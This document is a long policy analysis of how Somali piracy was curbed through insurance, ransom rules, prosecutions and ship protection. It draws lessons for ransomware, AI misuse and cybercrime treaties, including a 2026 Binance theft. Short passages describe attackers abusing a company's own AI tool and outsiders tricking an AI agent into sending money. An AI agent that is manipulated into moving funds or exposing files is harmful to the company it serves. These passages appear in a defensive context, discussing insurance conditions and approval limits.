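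Competition law stops rival insurers from agreeing on common terms, but it lets a single insurer charge careless owners more. An insurer that did so alone might lose those owners to a competitor. Jan Kopernicki, who ran Shell's shipping business, thought the mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities might be more willing to charge careless owners more. Their members pay one another's claims, so each has a reason to object when another is careless.

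The underwriters did not persuade the committee, which recommended that insurers at least charge more to operators who ignored the guidance. When the House debated the report that November, one speaker called the insurers' representatives "extraordinarily complacent" and asked why premiums did not vary with compliance (Parallel Parliament's *Piracy*, 2010).

Two years later, One Earth reported that insurers now frequently required owners to follow the industry guide before covering a voyage. It assumed that a quarter of ships got a 30 percent discount on war-risk premiums for carrying armed guards in 2011, and that half got 40 percent in 2012.

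These discounts were too small to explain why owners hired guards. For the tanker above, hiring guards cut the war-risk premium by $4,100 if the owner also had ransom cover, and by $8,200 if not. Guards could also lower the price of ransom cover, but even if that cover had become free, the owner would have saved only $16,600 in total, little more than a third of the price of a guard team.

Refusing cover was probably a stronger tool than offering discounts. Owners could ignore a discount, but they could hardly sail uninsured, because banks that lend against ships normally require insurance. Insurers negotiated each contract privately, so it is hard to establish how often they refused cover. The order of events suggests that insurers mostly reinforced a change that owners and flag states had begun.

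### The ransom for the Polar

The tanker Polar left St Petersburg in autumn 2010 with 69,493 tonnes of fuel oil for Singapore. Its owner, Herculito Maritime, had chartered it to Clearlake Shipping for the voyage, and Gunvor, a trading company, ended up with the oil. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Herculito Maritime Ltd and others v Gunvor International BV and others* (2024) sets out how these companies divided the risk of piracy and later disputed that division.

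A Gulf of Aden clause in the hire contract required Clearlake, the charterer, to pay up to $40,000 of any extra insurance premium and up to $20,000 in crew bonuses. The two companies would share the cost of other protection equally. Herculito paid to extend its war-risk policy to the listed areas for up to 14 days. It also bought ransom cover of up to $5 million from Griffin Underwriting for a single voyage, starting on 25 October.

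Pirates seized the ship five days later and kept her for 300 days. The owner was responsible for negotiating, but the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Piracy off the coast of Somalia* (2012) found that many owners and insurers had contracts with professional negotiators. It also found that planes or helicopters usually dropped the cash. On 26 August 2011 the pirates released the Polar for $7.7 million, $2.7 million more than the ransom policy covered.

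Herculito then claimed part of the cost from the owners of the cargo under a very old rule of shipping law called general average. If somebody makes a sacrifice or pays an expense to save a whole voyage, everyone whose property is saved shares the cost in proportion to its value. For example, using invented values, if the ship was worth $30 million and the oil $45 million, the oil's owner would owe 60 percent of the $7.7 million, or $4.62 million. The actual claim included other costs, and the judgment gives it as $5.91 million in one paragraph and $4.83 million in another. The cargo's insurers had to guarantee payment before the ship unloaded at Singapore.

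Gunvor and the cargo insurers refused to contribute to the ransom. They argued that Herculito had bought insurance for exactly this event, and that the charterer had agreed to help pay for that insurance, so Herculito should recover the money only from its insurers. Three arbitrators agreed in January 2020. A High Court judge overturned their decision later that year, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judge's ruling in 2021.

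In January 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously decided that the cargo owners had to contribute. Lord Hamblen, who wrote the judgment, held that the contract did not make insurance the only remedy. In return for the charterer's money, the owner had given up the right to refuse to sail through the Gulf of Aden because of the known piracy risk. The policies did not insure the two companies jointly, and the holders of the cargo documents had never promised to pay any premium. He noted that companies can easily rule out such claims in the contract.

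An insurer that has paid a claim can generally bring claims against others in its client's name. The ruling, which came more than twelve years after the pirates left the ship, therefore makes it easier for a ship's insurers to recover part of a ransom from the cargo's insurers.

Spreading a ransom over several insurers helps an owner survive it, but may also make the owner bargain less hard. Herculito still had good reason to hold out for a lower price, since it had to find $2.7 million beyond its cover and could not be sure of recovering any of it.

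### Whether owners should have paid

Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, complained in March 2011 that many shipping companies saw ransoms as "the price of doing business". Stephen Askins, a marine insurance lawyer, told the Commons committee that the industry would much rather not pay, but that "there is no other way to secure the release of the crews". Navies seldom stormed captured ships because they feared the pirates would kill the hostages.

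Clinton's side could argue that ransoms funded further attacks. In the previous section's example, investors got $1.2 million from a $4 million ransom, enough for 40 more expeditions at $30,000 each. If 2.8 percent of those captured a ship, they would produce 1.12 further captures on average, so each ransom could pay for the next one. If ship protection halved the chance of success, the figure would drop to 0.56. Pirates did not reinvest everything, and spent some of the money on houses and cars. On these figures, ransoms could probably sustain piracy only while enough ships remained easy to capture.

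Paying a ransom also raised the price for the next owner. The Commons committee reported that the average ransom rose from about $600,000 in 2007 to close to $5 million in 2011, and one witness compared the rise to a housing boom. Mark Brownrigg, of the British shipping industry's trade association, said that companies did not work together to limit ransoms. Each owner had reason to settle quickly. One Earth estimated that a captured bulk carrier lost about $525,000 a month in charter income, so an owner who spent three more months bargaining to save $1 million would end up worse off.

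The economist Anja Shortland describes a more disciplined market in *Kidnap* (2019), a study of kidnapping on land. A few insurers at Lloyd's dominate kidnap insurance and rely on a few specialist consultants, who bargain slowly so that kidnappers do not come to expect a larger ransom each time. The Lords committee wanted something similar at sea and recommended that ransom policies require experienced negotiators.

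A ban on payment would go further by requiring every owner to refuse. It would work if pirates believed the ban would hold and gave up, but the crews they already held would suffer first. Owners could also pay secretly or through a company in another country. The Commons committee therefore opposed making payment a crime and wanted the authorities to pursue the ransom money and those who profited from it. A new task force soon aimed to stop commercial payments, according to Lloyd's List's *UK MPs' debate to focus on ransom payment*, but Britain never outlawed ransoms to pirates.

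English courts had meanwhile accepted that owners could pay and insure ransoms. In *Masefield v Amlin* (2010), a cargo owner argued that its goods were a total loss once pirates had taken the ship. The judge disagreed because a ransom was likely to recover the goods, and he held that paying one was not illegal.

The United States did not ban ransoms either, but it made them legally risky. In April 2010 President Obama signed an executive order that froze the assets of people held responsible for the conflict in Somalia and prohibited Americans from dealing with them. The list included two pirate leaders, Abshir Abdillahi and Mohamed Abdi Garaad. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, the order in effect requires insurers involved in a piracy case to contact the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. Compliance was difficult because insurers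 could seldom know who would share a ransom.

Washington also tried to put the two men on a UN sanctions list, but Britain blocked this. Ministers explained that British law had no defence of duress for such cases, so the authorities might prosecute people who had paid to save lives.

Governments could have learned more from these payments without banning them. British companies negotiated ransoms and delivered the cash, and they told the Commons committee that they were willing to share what they knew. The committee heard that officials had shown little interest when companies offered information about ransom deliveries. The committee asked for a proper channel for reporting payments.

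### What cyber insurers can require

Cyber insurance is the nearest equivalent to the cover shipowners bought for the Gulf of Aden. After a break-in, a policy may pay for investigators, repairs, lawsuits and sometimes a ransom. In the transfer test's terms, it acts on the target and on money. Like a patched network, it works whichever kind of AI model the intruder used.

Insurers usually ask applicants whether staff need a second proof of identity besides a password, whether backups are out of an intruder's reach, and how quickly the applicant repairs known flaws. A client that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had been attacked with ransomware. The manufacturer had stated that it used a second proof of identity throughout, but according to Travelers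 it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Inspections before an attack would serve both sides better, because a client in this position learns about the problem when it most needs the money.

The evidence that insurance improves security is mixed. Researchers at the London think tank RUSI concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had not yet done much to improve clients' security practices. In a second study, *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), they found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay a ransom than uninsured ones, but thought insurers could do more to make payment a last resort.

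Tom Meurs and colleagues (2023) studied 481 ransomware attacks in the Netherlands and likewise found that insurance did not make payment more frequent. But among victims who paid, those with insurance paid 2.8 times as much as those without. Victims with recoverable backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. Some of these differences may arise because organisations with good backups are also better prepared in other ways. Still, the results suggest that an insurer that requires working backups could do more against extortion than one that only negotiates well.

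In *The Government Behind Insurance Governance* (2023), Shortland and the legal scholar Tom Baker compare ransomware with older forms of crime and argue that private insurers control such risks well only when governments support them. Somalia fits this view, because insurers there could count on patrols and on convictions for some of the pirates. Cyber insurers can count on much less government help.

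Cyber insurers also have less reach than the London market had. Nearly every large merchant ship needed war-risk cover, but many small businesses have no cyber policy, and pensioners deceived by fraudsters have no insurer setting conditions on their behalf. Insurance also offers little help against biological weapons, which policies commonly exclude. It is most useful against network intrusion and extortion.

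### Paying to get data back

OFAC treats ransomware much as it treated piracy. In guidance issued in 2020 and revised in 2021, it warned that insurers, banks and consultants who help pay a ransom may break the law if the money reaches a person under sanctions, even if they did not know it would. It promised more lenient treatment for those who report the attack and cooperate with the police. This gives victims an incentive to share information, whereas Britain's shipping companies had to volunteer it.

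North Carolina banned its state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware demands in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to make other victims notify it before paying. Australia has required larger businesses to report a payment within 72 hours since May 2025.

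Partial bans could push gangs toward victims who are still allowed to pay. They could also fail to deter anyone, because an intruder who attacks thousands of networks automatically may not know or care which victims can legally pay. A hospital that cannot restore its records faces a choice much like the shipowner's, with patients at risk instead of the crew.

A ransom also buys less than it did off Somalia, where owners got their ships back once the pirates left. A data thief can keep a copy after being paid. In early 2024 the American payments processor Change Healthcare paid a ransomware gang $22 million. The gang's partner in the attack complained that he had not received his share, and a second group then demanded money for the same data. Victims therefore have much less reason to pay when the threat is publication.

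Ransoms attracted people to Somali piracy and paid for the boats. Someone whose AI-assisted extortion attempts cost a few hundred dollars each does not need an earlier ransom to pay for them. A ban on ransom payments could still make extortion less attractive, but it would not leave such an attacker short of funds, as it might have left a pirate investor.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

Insurers have started deciding which AI losses to cover. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

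These exclusions mainly affect organisations that use AI themselves. If a hospital's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, the hospital's liability policy might no longer cover the claim. If criminals used AI to break into the hospital's computers, it would claim on its cyber policy instead. Some cyber insurers have widened their cover for such cases. Coalition, an American insurer, stated in 2024 that its policies covered money transfers that fraudsters obtained with deepfakes (fake recordings or images of real people).

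State-backed cyberattacks are a bigger gap in cover. In 2022 Lloyd's told its underwriters to exclude those that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Somali pirates worked for themselves, so nobody had to work out which government was behind a hijacking. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn whether a government directed it, and could face a long dispute with its insurer over it.

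A small market has also developed for AI-only insurance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a Canadian firm, Armilla, began offering cover through Lloyd's for losses from AI that performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) with a security standard and independent audits. The standard also calls for safeguards against people using agents for cyberattacks. This arrangement is the closest AI equivalent to a shipping insurer making the protection guide a condition of cover.

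These products, however, mostly insure businesses against their own AI going wrong. An insurer has reason to demand precautions only from those whose losses it covers. If a criminal uses a hosted model to rob a stranger, the provider seldom has to compensate the victim, so the provider's insurer has little reason to ask how well the provider screens users. Laws that made providers pay when their safeguards were negligent would change that. This liability would be much harder to insure for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw a model after the first claim, and an insurer might have to cover its misuse for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

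### What could serve as a listed area

The Joint War Committee's list worked partly because it was simple. Everyone could see where an area began, insurers could check a ship's position, and an owner could often choose another route. Because the committee named only the dangerous areas, rival insurers could share its list without agreeing on prices. AI misuse has no geographic area to list, but a list could include several other things.

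| What insurers could list | How they could check | What a client could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products with flaws that intruders are exploiting | Scan the client's systems from the internet | Update, replace or disconnect the product | The list may be out of date within days |
| Sectors that intruders often attack, such as healthcare | Look at the client's business | Almost nothing | It charges victims for being victims |
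| AI agents that spend money or change systems without a person's approval | Inspect settings and records | Add limits or require approval | Staff can change a setting unnoticed |
| Models or providers with weak safeguards | Commission independent tests | Choose another provider | Criminals do not need insurance |

A list of products would be the easiest to introduce, because parts of it already exist. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a catalogue of software flaws that intruders are known to exploit, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. Insurers also have claims data that show which products are dangerous. The cyber insurer Coalition reported that in 2023, clients with a particular Cisco security device open to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Some of that gap may come from careless clients rather than the device, but an insurer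 can charge for the risk without knowing the cause.

Two weeks' notice is enough for a shipowner but would be too long for a software flaw. If AI models can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, insurers would have to warn clients the same day and give them a short time to fix it before raising their premiums. Many small clients could not meet that deadline without help.

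Insurers could list a whole sector as easily as they list an area of sea, but a hospital cannot leave healthcare the way a ship can avoid those waters. A higher premium would take money the hospital needs for repairs. Insurers could avoid some of these problems by instead listing a practice common in the sector, such as connecting old medical machines to the same network as the office computers.

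Listing risky uses of AI agents would address a different danger, in which an outsider tricks a company's own agent into sending money or revealing files. An insurer could charge its normal rate for agents that only draft payments and extra for agents that can send them. The client would tell the insurer before switching on an agent that can send payments, as a shipowner does before a voyage into a listed area.

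A list of badly protected models would put pressure on honest customers rather than on people who misuse the models. Honest businesses might leave a listed provider, and the lost income could persuade it to improve its safeguards. But someone who runs an open-weight model at home to write ransomware has no insurer to notify, and weak safeguards suit him better.

Any of these lists would also have to work when many clients make claims at once. Pirates needed men to guard every ship they held, which limited how many they could take. A single flaw in widely used software could let intruders into thousands of networks in the same week. Insurers might then withdraw cover, as some did in the Persian Gulf in March 2026. Hospitals and water companies would have to keep running without it, whereas a tanker can wait in port until cover returns.

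## Arresting and trying pirates

Razor wire and insurance premiums made hijacking less profitable but left the pirates free to try again. To keep them ashore, somebody had to arrest them, try them and put them in prison. For several years, the navies instead released most of the pirates they caught.

### Who may try a pirate

A state can normally punish a crime only if it has some connection to the crime, such as when it happened on the state's territory or one of its citizens took part. Piracy is the oldest exception. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people on board and try them in its own courts. Lawyers call this universal jurisdiction. Chadwick, in *Modern piracy is a bigger problem than you might think*, describes how colonial courts relied on it against the pirates of the Caribbean. They usually hanged captives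 within days, and hanged as many as 600 between 1716 and 1726. A modern court has to provide lawyers, interpreters and witnesses, so trying pirates now costs far more.

The power does not extend to territorial waters, which reach up to twelve nautical miles from the coast. An attack there is legally armed robbery at sea, and only the coastal state may police it. Somalia's transitional government lacked the means to do so, which gave pirates a refuge close to home.

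Resolution 1816, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 2 June 2008, removed that refuge for six months. It let states working with the transitional government enter Somali waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates, provided that the government had notified the UN Secretary-General in advance (United Nations, *Security Council Condemns Acts of Piracy, Armed Robbery off Somalia’s Coast*, 2008). The government had consented in a letter that February. Indonesia, Vietnam, Libya and China all stressed that the permission covered Somali waters only. In December, Resolution 1846 renewed the permission for twelve months and extended it to regional organisations such as the EU (United Nations, *Security Council Decides States, Regional Organizations May Use ‘All Necessary Means’*, 2008).

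Resolution 1816 also called on states to cooperate in deciding who would try the suspects, but it did not oblige any of them to hold a trial. *Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of a University of Amsterdam dissertation on piracy, notes that the Council's piracy resolutions urged and encouraged states rather than instructing them.

### Why navies let suspects go

In September 2008 the Danish warship Absalon captured ten suspected pirates, held them for six days and put them ashore on a Somali beach. Danish officials did not think they could prosecute the men in Denmark. They also could not hand the men to Somali authorities, because the rule of non-refoulement in international law forbids sending people to a place where they risk torture.

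Other navies had similar difficulties. Jack Lang, the UN special adviser who proposed a special court for pirates in January 2011, estimated that navies released more than nine in ten of the suspects they caught.

Some countries had never made piracy by foreigners a crime in their own law. Evidence was also a problem, since pirates could throw their guns and ladders overboard before a boarding party arrived, and the sailors they had attacked might be on another ocean by the time of the trial.

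Suspects also had a right to see a judge promptly, which was hard to respect on a warship days from port. A lower court in Mauritius stopped one case because the French navy had held the suspects aboard for 18 days. The Supreme Court there reversed that decision, holding that the relevant question was whether the men had received a fair trial. In December 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France in two other cases because French police had held Somali suspects for another 48 hours after they reached France instead of taking them straight to a judge.

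Even a country with good evidence and suitable laws had reasons to avoid a trial. A court in Hamburg needed almost two years to try ten Somalis for boarding the German container ship Taipan. Convicts might also ask for asylum after their release. A trial is a public good, like a patrol, because it removes pirates who threaten everyone's ships while only one country pays for it.

### Trials in the region and prisons in Somalia

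The coalition partly closed the gap by paying for trials closer to Somalia. The EU signed agreements with Kenya and the Seychelles in 2009, and with Mauritius in 2011, that let it hand over suspects. Other countries made their own arrangements. The agreement with Kenya guaranteed suspects prompt proceedings and the presumption of innocence, and let the EU and humanitarian agencies visit them. These terms made it easier for European navies to hand suspects over without violating non-refoulement.

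The UN Office on Drugs and Crime helped provide courtrooms, trained lawyers and up-to-date piracy laws. Naval crews got guides on assembling evidence that a court would accept. According to *Concluding Remarks*, judges also helped by reading the law broadly. Some convicted a whole group of pirates based on a common intention, so prosecutors did not have to prove which man had fired or climbed the ladder.

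The system depended on a few willing countries. Kenya ended its agreement with the EU in 2010, complaining that other states had left it too much of the burden, and then accepted suspects only case by case. That November a Kenyan judge ruled that the country's courts had no jurisdiction over piracy on the high seas. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 2012.

The Seychelles, with about 90,000 people, had too little prison space for foreign pirates serving long sentences. The UN office therefore arranged to refurbish prisons in Hargeisa, the capital of Somaliland, and in Puntland. Pirates caught by a European frigate and convicted in the Seychelles could then serve their sentences among people who spoke their language. The Seychelles sent the first 17 convicts to Hargeisa in March 2012. This was the practical help from Somali authorities that Jakobsen credits.

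The UN office counted 1,148 suspects and convicts in 21 countries in 2013. *Captain Phillips strikes back* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2014) gives a 2014 figure of about 1,350, also in 21 countries, and describes all of them as convicted. Hijackings had nearly stopped by then, so the increase probably came more from slow trials or better counting than from new arrests.

Firhan Ali, a former pirate who had taken part in five hijackings, told the newspaper that frequent arrests of "our top-notch guys" had left the gangs unable to coordinate. Alan Cole of the UN office thought that seeing so many men fail to return deterred others. But the decline in piracy had several causes, and the statistical evidence in the next section shows no measurable effect of the courts on attacks.

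### Why so few financiers stood trial

Most of the prisoners were men who had gone to sea. Courts tried only a handful of the people who had paid for the boats, although the law of the sea counts facilitating piracy as piracy. Courts used this rule to convict people who had never left land.

Financiers and gang leaders were difficult to catch. The Christian Science Monitor reported that most financiers were in Kenya or the United Arab Emirates, far from any warship. Some gang leaders were barely hiding. Isse Yuluh's gang had collected ransoms of $3 million for a Danish family and $12 million for two merchant ships. When he announced in May 2014 that he had "renounced piracy", no court had tried him.

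Belgian undercover police lured Afweyne, an entrepreneur who had helped turn piracy into an industry, by posing as film-makers and inviting him to advise on a film about his life. They arrested him when he landed in Brussels in October 2013, and in 2016 a Belgian court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. American agents similarly lured Ali Mohamed Ali, who had negotiated for pirates, by inviting him to a conference that did not exist. A jury acquitted him of piracy in 2013.

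Imprisoning crews was a weak substitute for convicting investors. An investor whose crew was imprisoned in Kenya lost an expedition worth about $30,000, but he could recruit another crew because ordinary pirates earned more from their share of one ransom than they could expect to earn on land.

### Finding and reaching someone who misuses AI

Prosecuting pirates worked, as far as it did, because warships could arrest suspects outside any country's territory and any state could then try them under universal jurisdiction. Even so, navies often held suspects whom no court was willing to try. Police who investigate AI misuse usually have more trouble catching the suspect. If a man in one country uses a model to rob someone in another, several courts may be able to try him without universal jurisdiction, but the police first have to catch him.

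If the offender used a hosted model, police with a warrant can ask the provider for the account's contact details, payment records and internet addresses, and sometimes for the requests themselves. But an experienced offender may have registered with a stolen identity or worked through someone else's hacked computer, so the trail may lead to another victim.

When an offender uses an open-weight model, investigators have no provider to ask, so they lose their best source of evidence. Prosecution is still possible, but they have to start from the crime and follow the money, the rented servers and the offender's mistakes, as they did before such models existed.

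Knowing an offender's name may not be enough to bring him to trial either. In 2018 the United States charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry ransomware, but he has never appeared in an American court. Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean accused of laundering money, was living in Malaysia, which extradited him to the United States in 2021. Like Afweyne, he could be arrested because he was outside his own country.

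Prosecution has better prospects against ordinary fraud, since most governments want to stop it. In 2026 Interpol reported 1,462 arrests and more than $105 million recovered in a crackdown on cybercrime in Africa. The arrests outnumber the pirates who were in prison in 2014, although many may not lead to convictions. Arresting someone who works alone with an AI model ends his operation, whereas a pirate investor could replace an arrested crew. But if starting up costs little, others can easily take his place.

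### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Countries have worked together on computer crime since the early 2000s under the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The parties include the United States but not Russia, China or North Korea. A treaty that included those three countries could help investigators in the places where many offenders work.

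The UN General Assembly adopted such a treaty in December 2024, after Russia started the process. The convention requires its parties to outlaw hacking, interference with data and computer systems, online fraud, laundering the proceeds and several sexual offences. They must also help one another obtain electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it was committed with a computer.

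The UN Cybercrime Convention does not create an offence of AI misuse. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) explains that the convention is technologically neutral, so it can cover a break-in whether or not the intruder used an AI model.

Seventy-two states signed the UN Cybercrime Convention at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, expected the treaty to get the 40 ratifications it needed soon. India, Germany and Canada signed during 2026, but by 4 December only three of the 96 signatories had ratified it (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States had not signed. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it will not help investigators soon.

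The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, with their conditions. Qatar does not accept the articles on sexual offences. Vietnam will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same, as Azerbaijan does. All three reject the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

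The convention lets a state refuse to extradite its own citizens, and many do. A state that refuses only because the suspect is its citizen must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks. That could work with a fraudster who embarrasses his government, but it would achieve little with a hacker who works for his.

Civil society groups objected to the treaty throughout the negotiations because it extends police powers and leaves safeguards largely to each country's own law. A government that treats criticism as a serious crime could ask another state for help obtaining a critic's messages. The other state may refuse if it has good reason to think the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, but this protects the critic only if that state examines the request closely and is willing to refuse.

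Anjum and Abdalla also worry about what governments may add. China has proposed an offence of deliberately spreading false information with AI. Under its proposals, companies that provide technical support, advertising or payments could also be liable if they should have known that criminals were using them. Russia's draft covers extremism, "offenses involving historical content" and the criminal use of AI, and provides for more online surveillance. The EU wants evidence of a gap before any new offence is added, and Britain would also ask whether other treaties already fill it. In January 2027, governments are due to consider whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol.

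An AI offence that covered false information would be a poor tool against intrusion and could make democratic countries less willing to share evidence of any kind. The proposal on companies is harder to judge because providers of hosted models do sometimes have warning signs of abuse. But a "should have known" standard might push them to watch all their users more closely, including people whose governments want to read their conversations.

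The piracy coalition avoided such arguments by relying on an existing treaty and adding small agreements where it needed them. *Concluding Remarks* argues that governments may have missed a chance to modernise the law of piracy by doing this. For AI misuse, agreements between a few countries on evidence and extradition would probably produce results sooner than a global treaty, though they would leave out the countries where the most dangerous offenders live.

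### The theft from Binance

Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it also holds responsible for the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, dismissed the accusation as "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*).

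If the FBI is right that North Korea's government is behind the hacking, the hackers are unlikely to be arrested while they stay at home. Somalia's government asked foreign navies into its waters, but North Korea's is itself the accused. North Korea signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi but has not ratified it, and the United States has not signed. Even if both had joined, North Korea could refuse extradition and leave the case to its own prosecutors. The Security Council is unlikely to help, since Russia used its veto in 2024 to end the work of the UN experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea.

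Investigators had more success with the money. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reports that companies in the industry froze about $2.7 billion, or 43 percent of the total, and that the US Justice Department got court authority to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it. The department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced proceedings to forfeit more than $1.1 billion. A court can order forfeiture of property without having the thief in custody. Piracy investigators had no comparable option, because ransoms dropped from planes in cash left no public record of where the money went next.

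The thieves moved the rest quickly. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 12,000 digital wallets and 40,000 transactions, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hacking, said the group usually sells stolen funds to Chinese launderers immediately. Police who follow the money may therefore find the launderers rather than the hackers. Prosecuting the launderers would still make the next theft less profitable, if China cooperated.

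### How much AI mattered in the theft

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was "making hacking so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Security experts think the hackers may have used AI to study targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports this view from Bloomberg and notes that nobody has confirmed it. The experts base it mainly on how complex and precise recent attacks have been, but a well-funded group with years of practice could also improve without AI.

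Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, disagrees. Binance's investigation described a fake job interview and malicious software hidden in an advertisement, which gave the hackers access to engineers' computers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal said that the attackers used familiar methods and that "None of it required a model." He made one exception, for 20 October, when the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal's firm sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. Still, his account follows the published sequence of events more closely than the experts' inference does.

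The two sides are partly answering different questions. The attackers could have managed without AI and still used it to save time on research or messages. Such use would leave little trace on Binance's computers. AI's only publicly documented part in the break-in was the step on 20 October. Elliptic's co-founder thought the laundering was automated under human supervision, not run by an AI agent.

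That one step counts as AI misuse, since the attackers deliberately used a model to cause harm. But banning offenders from hosted models would not have prevented it, because the attackers did not need their own account. If the tool relied on an outside provider's model, the provider would have seen requests from a legitimate customer. Binance was in a better position to stop the attackers, by limiting what the tool could reach and requiring a person to approve unusual actions.

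## Which measures ended the hijackings

People who took part in the campaign credited nearly everything the coalition did. Bueger quotes four reasons that Donna Hopkins, who had chaired the Contact Group, gave for the decline in 2013: shipowners protected and armed their ships, navies cooperated, more countries tried pirates, and Somali coastal communities began driving pirates out. Bueger adds that most officials working on piracy shared her view. Anyone who wants to copy the campaign can't tell from this list how much each measure contributed.

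### Nine years of attack reports

In *How Super Controllers Prevent Crimes*, Townsley, Leclerc and Tatham (2016) tried to separate the effects of naval patrols, trials and ship protection. They used reports from 2006 to 2014 that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency collected, leaving out incidents in ports. They counted failed attacks as well as successful ones, so their figures show how often pirates attacked, whether or not they succeeded.

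The method, segmented regression, fits a trend line to the counts and allows it to jump or change slope on the date when a measure begins. In an invented example, attacks start at 10 a month and rise by one each month, reaching 22 after a year. A measure then begins, and attacks drop to 15 at once and fall by half an attack each month after that. A year later there are 9 attacks a month, while the old trend would have reached 34. The measure's estimated effect is the difference, 25 fewer attacks that month.

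Weather and shipping traffic also affect the number of attacks. Skiffs struggle in rough monsoon seas, so attacks fall in those seasons whatever the navies do, and heavier traffic gives pirates more targets. The researchers allowed for both.

Researchers found that the patrols reduced piracy near the transit corridor but spread it across the Indian Ocean. Ship protection brought a quick and widespread fall in attacks. Townsley writes in *Preventing Piracy off Somalia* that it returned piracy to the levels before its rise, and that the effect had lasted. He compares the patrols to saturation policing, in which officers flood a neighbourhood and drug dealers move a few streets away. Pirates could not escape razor wire and lookouts by going further out, because ships carried these protections with them.

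The courts had no detectable effect on attacks. Townsley thinks the patrols partly undermined the courts, because pirates who had moved out into the ocean were harder to arrest. The Conversation's *Want to stop Somali piracy?* suggests another reason, that the business never ran short of recruits. The business depended on protection ashore during the months when pirates held a ship, and imprisoning a pirate crew did not remove that protection.

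### Why the dates matter

Segmented regression works best when measures start at clearly different times. Off Somalia several began almost together.

| Measure | First steps | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Naval patrols | Patrol area in August 2008 | Three multinational missions by August 2009 |
| Protection guide | First edition in early 2009 | Fourth edition in 2011 |
| Armed guards | Some ships, against industry advice | A quarter to a half of ships in the Gulf of Aden in 2012 |
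| Trials in the region | EU agreements with Kenya and the Seychelles in 2009 | Convicts moved to Hargeisa from March 2012 |

Attacks kept rising until 2011, two years after the first guide came out. A quick effect from ship protection therefore fits the guide's fourth edition and the spread of armed guards better than it fits the original advice. The study's abstract credits detailed guidance, while Townsley's commentary counts guards as ship protection. The result is best read as the combined effect of wire, speed, lookouts and armed guards.

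The method also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Somali piracy could not have grown indefinitely, since pirates needed men and money to guard and feed every crew they held, and in January 2011 they already held 32 ships. If growth was about to slow anyway, the regression overstates the effect of that year's measures.

The courts filled prisons gradually over several years, so there was no single month in which the trend line should have bent. The finding is therefore good evidence that opening the courts did not cause a sudden drop, but weaker evidence that removing more than a thousand men from the coast made no difference.

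*Public versus Private Protection against Crime*, by the World Bank economists Do, Ma and Ruiz Ortega (2016), estimates how strongly piracy responded to more warships and to more guards. It uses a structural model, a set of equations for how pirates and shipowners make decisions, fitted to data on attacks, hijackings and ransoms. The model can simulate a year with navies and no guards, which never happened, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the equations describe real pirates.

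They also assessed whether one ship's guards raised or lowered the risk to other ships. Pirates turned away by a guarded tanker might attack the next ship instead, or, if they could not tell which ships had guards, might give up on all of them.

### Attacks that failed

Another way to judge ship protection is to compare attacks that succeeded with attacks that failed. *Situational crime prevention and worldwide piracy* (Shane, Piza and Mandala, 2015) does this for 4,902 attacks around the world that crews reported to the International Maritime Bureau between 2000 and 2013. About half failed, meaning the pirates never got aboard or left with nothing.

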